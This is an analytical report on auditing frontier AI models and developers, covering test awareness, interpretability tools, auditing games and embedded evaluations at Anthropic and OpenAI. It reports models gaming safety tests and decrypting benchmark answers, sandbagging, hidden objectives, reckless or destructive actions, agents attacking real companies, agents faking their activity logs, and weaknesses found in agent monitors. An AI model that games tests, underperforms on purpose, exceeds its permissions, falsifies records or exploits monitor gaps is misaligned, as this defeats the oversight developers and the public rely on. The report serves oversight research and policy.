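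Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US rivals within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment (whether its goals and behaviour match what its developer intends) because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

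Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's score on ordinary tests. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Anthropic's did in the summer 2026 incidents when they took real companies for part of an exercise. A model that has learned to expect tests may be careless when the consequences are real, so ideally it would behave the same way in both situations. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but when a model recognizes a test and doesn't say so, this is hard to detect without access to its activations.

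### Effort, time and timing

The Zero Energy results also show how much a score can depend on the evaluator's effort. In February 2026 AISI estimated how fast the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was growing. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, for this estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. A limit of 2.5 million would have stopped a typical run long before it succeeded, and the evaluator might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

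A fixed limit on testing is useful for comparing models, and evaluators have to stop somewhere. But attackers may spend more than evaluators, and they have longer to find better tools and instructions. Ziosi and colleagues note that tests often give models less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Evaluators who report a failed attempt should therefore describe how hard they tried.

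Evaluators may also have very little time. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, and AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. Four days were enough because the cyber range already existed and the model was fast. At GPT-6 Astra's median pace, an evaluator could have completed only two full attempts in sequence, though running several at once would have helped. If the model had shown an unexpected ability, nobody could have built a new range to test it in that time.

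A test just before release also comes too late for some risks. While GPT-6 Astra was still upcoming, OpenAI said that preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level. The company therefore already had a model that might be able to attack hardened targets, and its internal use could have caused harm before customers had access. A model meant only for internal use, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, would never go through a pre-release test.

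Testing earlier would help, but testing is itself risky. The summer 2026 incidents happened during tests, and some agents in AISI's own July tests also took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Cutting off internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy, makes such accidents less likely but also makes the test less realistic.

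## Examining and adjusting models from the inside

When a model recognises a test without saying so, its activations may still show signs of that recognition. An evaluator with white-box access can look for those signs. Interpretability, the field that studies them, tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of usually thousands of numbers for each token, called the activation vector and written *h* below. The activations depend on the text, so they contain information about how the model is handling a particular request. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions, which are combinations of many numbers that tend to rise together when the text involves, say, French or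 a programming error.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates from activations whether some property is present. To build a lie probe, a researcher collects lies and honest answers, records the activations for each, and fits a formula that separates the two groups:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

The list *w* holds one learned weight for each activation, and *w*·*h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant *b* shifts the total, and the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns it into *p*, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is a lie. The calculation takes so little computing that a developer could check every answer a model gives.

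When the probe raises an alarm, the model's activations resemble those of the lies in the training set, but the model may not be lying. If every lie in the training set came from a conversation in which the model was instructed to deceive, the probe may have learned to detect those instructions rather than lying.

Even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is a lie, and a probe catches 95% of lies but also wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. In a million answers, it would catch 95 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest answers. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, would be correct.

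If 1 answer in 10 were a lie, 91% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. A benchmark where lies are common can therefore make a probe look much more trustworthy than it would be in everyday use.

The probe is still good for screening, because a reviewer who reads the 10,094 flagged answers instead of all million will find 95 of the 100 lies, but it would be a poor basis for a fine. If a second probe were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 47% of the answers flagged by both would be lies. Probes trained on similar examples probably would not make independent mistakes.

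### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only the property its builder chose. A sparse autoencoder can also turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for. It is a small neural network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

The list *f* records how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The vector *ĥ* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *h*. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and constants *b* to minimise

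‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

A researcher or another AI model then labels each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

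An overseer can use the features to form hypotheses about what a model is doing. But the labels are educated guesses, and a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might also be active while the model summarises a crime novel. The autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect, and an overseer cannot see what it leaves out.

### Circuit tracing

An active feature may have no effect on the model's answer, so researchers use circuit tracing to try to work out which features affect it. They replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of features, run this version on one prompt, and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. They then map these contributions in a diagram, from the words of the prompt to the answer. The diagram might show, for example, that a model refused a chemistry question because of a particular compound and not the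 user's tone.

The substitute may reach the same answer by a different route from the real model, in which case the diagram is wrong. Researchers can check for this by suppressing a feature in the real model and seeing whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts. Even a correct diagram explains the model's answer to only one prompt.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it requires no white-box access if the developer shares the full text, and it is often very informative. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor tried to find biases that researchers had planted in other models. Its success without internal access correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the models mentioned the bias in their reasoning.

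The same result shows that an auditor who relies on a model's written reasoning is likely to miss a bias that the model does not mention. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that the causes of many behaviours in reasoning models were hard to predict, even from the visible reasoning. Anthropic made a related mistake in July, when it relied on what Claude had written to explain why its models had attacked real companies.

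### The auditing game

To test these tools, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described the best-known game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They taught a model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and to hide doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when this did not help the user, which led it to recommend bottled water too often, for example.

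Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model requests through an API, did not.

This is good evidence that auditors benefit from more than API access. It is weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents describing the flaws. And one team's failure does not prove that success was impossible with API access alone.

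Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed the game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings did so in 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

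The UK's AI Security Institute had a less encouraging result when it tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors classified only one of five models correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second, with more methods available. Coin tosses would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. Probes gave more useful evidence than reading transcripts, but harmless quirks in honest models also set them off. The team that built the models was trying to fool the auditors, so the game is more like an audit of a dishonest developer than of a careless one.

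### Newer benchmarks

Testing auditing tools on a handful of models cannot show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

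With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without internal access. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. Interpretability tools raised average success from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit. On those hardest to audit, they made the investigator slightly worse, partly because it followed noisy results instead of better lines of questioning.

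Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, where a model was biased against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, up from 1 without it. Two of the black-box tools each raised the figure to 15.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether interpretability helps an auditor who has already asked the model to explain itself. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following hidden rules. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. When the explanations were true, asking worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they were false or missing, methods that measure how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input improved an auditor's predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse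 autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Both benchmarks used planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than faults that develop by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) trained 61 models in seven ways and found that the training method strongly affected how easy a behaviour was to detect. More realistic training often made the behaviour harder to detect.

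Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by studying behaviours that had arisen naturally. In one case, Google's Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names were probably the cause. They then asked an AI to predict the effects of such edits, with or without information from the target model's activations. None of the three interpretability tools they tried, including sparse autoencoders, improved the predictions.

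The activations may still contain useful information. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never showed that one led to the other. The study also barred the AI from altering activations, and altering them might have revealed more. But an overseer with only black-box access already has a good way to find causes, which is to edit prompts and rerun the model, for $1 to $2 per investigation.

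Black-box audits also produce false alarms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor that saw only the predictions of 32 medical models found planted flaws in 96% of runs. It also reported many problems that the researchers checked and found did not exist.

### How much access an audit needs

Companies resist giving white-box access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data, so regulators need to know when an audit requires it. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to carry out three audit tasks while varying the auditor's model access, number of queries and compute. They measured compute by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

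| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer to a query, or its answer to a different one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Least access | Prediction only | Prediction only | Text of the reply |
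| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

For fairness, access to the model's internals made little difference. It reduced the average error in the estimated gap, which can range from 0 to 1, by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

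Auditors needed to see more than a model's yes-or-no predictions to detect manipulated answers, such as a lender responding to a question about one applicant with its model's decision on another. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they would rank a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made and however large their probe. Access to the model's raw numerical output added 0.08 to the probes' scores on average, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and more compute rarely helped.

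For lies, most of the benefit came from seeing a single layer. The layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 example transcripts and one layer scored 0.92, while an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no layers scored 0.90. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For Mistral, however, deeper layers kept helping, and extra transcripts could make up for missing access.

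A developer could therefore share activations from one layer, which would give an auditor most of what it needs to look for familiar lies while exposing much less than sharing the full weights would.

Unfamiliar lies are a bigger problem. Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on lies a model was instructed to tell, then tested them on others, such as a model pretending not to know something when a user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often slightly worsened performance on unfamiliar lies, probably because the probes became too specialised. A real auditor does not know in advance what kinds of lies a model tells, so the scores on unfamiliar lies are more relevant.

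The exact trade-offs may not hold elsewhere, because the classifiers were tiny, with only five inputs each, and a better probe might achieve more with the same resources. But the results suggest that a law should specify access, queries and compute together, based on what the auditor is trying to find out.

### Changing a model

When an overseer finds a fault in a model, the developer's main options are to steer the model, retrain it, restrict what it will do, or withdraw it. A regulator with the legal power could order any of these, but some are much easier to verify than others.

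Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The developer adds a chosen direction *v* to the activation vector, multiplied by a strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A negative α suppresses whatever the direction represents. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on models with planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. Suppressing the relevant features reduced the rate at which the models pursued these objectives from 100% to zero on prompts that normally triggered them. Accidental faults may be harder to locate, since nobody knows which prompts reveal them.

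Auditors can also use steering to investigate a model, but it can mislead them. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models towards honesty, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

To verify that a developer is steering a model as ordered, an outsider would need access to the systems that run it. The developer can turn steering off without changing the weights, and a few test conversations might not reveal the difference.

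Retraining changes the weights, so the correction applies wherever the developer uses the new version. An outsider can test the model before and after, but the training may hide a fault without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models extra training that made them much less likely to admit to hidden behaviours, but the models kept behaving that way. A regulator who orders retraining should therefore keep some tests secret from the developer.

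Retraining can also help an auditor detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Taylor and colleagues found that a small amount of training on the test itself restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. An auditor would also need permission to train a copy of the model, not just to inspect it.

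Restrictions on a model are easier to check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The earlier Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of interactions, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

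Outsiders could detect this arrangement without special access. paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that users suspected Anthropic had made Fable 5 less capable, and that an outside benchmarking company took a day to trace the change to the safeguards. Restrictions can block harmless work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

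A public restriction may not apply to the developer's own staff or to customers with special access. Outsiders can test the version on sale but may have no way to test the versions these groups use.

Governments can also force a developer to withdraw a model. Bike4Mind reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, and Fable 5 returned in July. Customers could confirm that the models were unavailable, but not whether Anthropic was still using them internally. It would be even harder to prove that a company had deleted every copy of a model's weights. If a developer withdrew a model that was never on sale, like OpenAI's prototype, the public would see no change.

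### Interpretability before release

The clearest public examples of interpretability in pre-release assessments come from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal signs that the model recognised it was being tested. When they suppressed these signs, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggested that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic assessed in April 2026. Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of deception and other concerning behaviour in that model.

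Later system cards used interpretability to help explain specific model actions. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If that is right, the company cannot dismiss them as simple misunderstandings, but the finding does not explain why the model went ahead.

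By November 2026, Anthropic was applying these tools to every transcript in its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. As cheema describes, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence for particular internal states from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the state to a concrete choice by the model. Using these scores, Anthropic put the share of transcripts in which recognising a test affected a choice at 43%.

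That figure depends on the judge's ability to identify causes. Karvonen and colleagues tested a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, and found that its descriptions explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a model's behaviour. If Anthropic's tools have the same weakness, the judge may often infer a cause from two things that merely appeared together. Outsiders would need access to the activations to check this.

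Pre-release audits also still rely heavily on people reading transcripts of what models do. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A researcher working with an AI agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence against the other two got lost in averages and summaries of about 2,100 transcripts. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what they were doing, so a deceptive model would have been a harder test.

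### Whether the law could rely on interpretability

Interpretability appeals to lawmakers because it might provide evidence that does not depend on the honesty of a model or its developer. A law could, for example, forbid a model's release if probes detect deception above a set level. Supporters can point out that regulators already use imperfect measurements, and that Anthropic's assessments have found things that ordinary testing would probably have missed.

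The evidence so far is too weak for a pass mark of this kind. Probes often fail on unfamiliar lies, and the best results for other tools come mainly from tests on faults that researchers planted. A pass mark would also give developers a reason to train a model until the probe stopped flagging it, which might make the probe useless without making the model more honest.

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) argues that tools applied after training are too weak for audits, and that developers should build models with a limited number of internal checkpoints that people can read. This could give legal inspections a firmer basis, but it would require developers to change how they build models and would do little for models already in use.

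Another option is to improve the standards for interpretability research itself. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines. A law could already require something similar of developers that cite interpretability as evidence of safety. It could require them to test their tools on faults planted by an independent team, publish how many faults they missed and how many false alarms they raised, and let an auditor repeat the analysis. An alarm would then be a reason to investigate further, and the absence of one would be evidence of safety only to the extent that those error rates justified.

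## Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor has to examine the company to learn things that a model's activations cannot show, such as whether anyone reads the alarms its agents set off, which passwords those agents hold, and what managers do when an engineer reports a problem.

### Risks that a model test misses

Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble began much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training long before customers could use either model.

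The risk from a model also depends heavily on the procedures around it. A model that occasionally tries something harmful is less dangerous in a company that monitors all its agents and responds quickly to alerts than in one that leaves alerts unread.

Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against "abstraction errors", which means judging the whole from one part examined in isolation. Suppose a tester correctly finds that a monitor catches 99% of agents' harmful actions. If the company runs the monitor on only half of its agents, and the other half misbehave just as often, it will catch slightly less than 50% of all harmful actions, and the company will still be unsafe.

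Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's digital systems, computing hardware and decision-making. The audits would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft or tampering, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. For each risk, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

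An audit of the company might find problems like OpenAI's handling of its early warnings, such as the agent that staff saw reaching the internet in late May. No test of the model would have shown that the company's leaders did not yet grasp the extent of the problem, but an auditor who could interview staff might have noticed.

METR tried a company-level assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were misaligned. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and METR used this along with other information.

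### The AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who spends a week reading documents the company selected can offer less confidence than one who spends a year with access to its staff and systems. Readers of an audit report need to know how much time and access the auditor had, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires the auditor to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks more broadly across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to aim for AAL-2 soon.

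An auditor at AAL-3 would take less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions. Higher levels are also likely to take longer, partly because the auditor has more to check.

According to Brundage and colleagues, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The difficulty is clearest at AAL-4. An auditor can test whether a log is genuine by comparing it with other records. But to rule out deception, the auditor would also have to know that the company had not kept a second log, left a model off the list or used some of its computers for undisclosed work. This would require something close to an independent account of everything the company's hardware was doing, and a company willing to let outsiders look almost anywhere. Brundage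 and colleagues call for research and pilot audits to make the upper levels practical. One of their ideas is to have an AI system analyse material too sensitive for the auditor to see directly, although the auditor would then have to trust that system.

Even at a high level, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their models, software and safeguards so often. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. An auditor might periodically review slow-changing matters such as safety culture, return after a major release or incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes daily.

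### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat producers.

Charnock and colleagues argue that this makes an assessment deeper and more secure. An evaluator who notices something odd in a log can ask the engineer who wrote the monitoring software about it and change the plan the same day. Sensitive material can stay in the building. If there is an incident, evaluators who already know the systems and have signed the contracts can start immediately.

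On-site evaluators also take up staff time and create risks for the company. They may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, or misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor.

They set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle:

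| Question | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work, and a stated reason for any refusal |
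| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, information security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of them in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
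| Who hears about unresolved problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body; eventually the government in the most serious cases |

The value of an audit depends on access, publication and timing together. A detailed report is of little use if the evaluators saw almost nothing, and the public learns little from broad access if the evaluators can publish only a paragraph. Timing matters because a developer that decides when to admit evaluators can wait until a problem has passed. Unannounced visits could prevent this, though evaluators who are always on site have less need of them.

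Charnock and colleagues, who argue for continuous presence, may underrate one of its disadvantages. People who share an office for years tend to become friendly, and an evaluator who depends on engineers for explanations may come to see problems as the engineers do. Rotating the evaluators would help, but would lose some of the familiarity that makes them useful.

### METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

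In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. A METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. METR reports that the staff member found several new vulnerabilities.

This is good evidence that an outsider can find weaknesses that a developer's own staff have missed, even in a short time. The evaluator also did not have to take Anthropic's word that the monitors worked, the kind of independence AAL-2 calls for. But the exercise covered only some of the systems, so the evaluator could not vouch for the rest. In April, Anthropic's models began the first of the intrusions that the company did not notice until July.

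The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was the second embedded assessment. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. Goyal, Cen and Ho reported that the evaluators were limited to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model and faced possible redactions by OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues also note that the evaluators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The evaluators had so much material that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

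Three researchers working eight-hour days for six days have 144 hours between them. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack covered about 17,600 actions, so the researchers would have had about 30 seconds for each one, even if they looked at none of OpenAI's own records.

This investigation probably belongs at AAL-1 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. It had some features of a higher level, since the researchers worked from internal evidence and not just OpenAI's summary of events. But they did not have the model, so they could not rerun the situation to see whether it would behave the same way. They also lacked direct access to the infrastructure data, which limited their ability to check the records they received. This was a particular problem because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so even an honest company could have given the researchers misleading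 records.

The scope was also far narrower than AAL-2 requires, covering only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in one incident. It would take a different kind of investigation, one that examines the organisation, to establish whether OpenAI's managers responded properly to the warning in late May. These limits don't mean that METR and Redwood did poor work. Their investigation was not an audit of OpenAI, and an incident investigation has to be fast and focused.

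The two organisations returned to OpenAI for a broader test of its defences. According to METR's account, published in October, one employee from each spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents for misaligned behaviour. They also found new vulnerabilities. Two exercises are a small sample, but outsiders found gaps in both companies' monitoring within three weeks, so more gaps are likely.

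### The terms now on offer

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators there employee-like access too. Both companies have signed a White House accord under which developers work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture,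 but its other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each agreement has its own scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms.

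| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Main subject | Risk assessments of the company's models | Whether models subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
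| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports, with restrictions on using what employees say | Editorial control, but no results about internal-only models |

METR's assignment at OpenAI covers only misaligned behaviour in a single training run, but within that run METR can choose its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The run is OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, which seems fair. It may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less information than METR's does.

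OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

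The restriction on employees' remarks may matter most. Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company skipped a safety test. If no document records the omission, OpenAI can keep the engineer's account out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had refused and explain how this limited its conclusions, which would reflect badly on OpenAI. The rule is partly justified, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip, but it gives the company a great deal of control over evidence that often exists only in employees' memories.

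Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one of these internal models. If Transluce found a similar danger in another one, the full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public might hear nothing about it.

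To its credit, OpenAI lets assessors describe the conditions under which they carried out their assessments. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. These disclosures should make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow review as a general endorsement.

Developers may also want time before a report comes out. In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), and the November agreements let it request delays. A delay is sensible for a flaw in a monitor, which an agent or an intruder could exploit once the details were public. It is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since nobody could use that in an attack. A fixed maximum delay would give the company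 time to fix a flaw without letting it postpone a finding about its managers indefinitely.

Overall, the terms Anthropic has announced for METR are clearly better than OpenAI's because the access is broader, the arrangement is open-ended and Anthropic has given up its veto. But "employee-like" can mean many things, and what METR manages to publish will be the best evidence of what it means at Anthropic.

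### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue for conclusions about how dangerous its models are. METR has reviewed several of these reports, and its reviews show how a company can reach a defensible conclusion with poor evidence.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the argument rested on a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, and accepted it only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do the work.

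In the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

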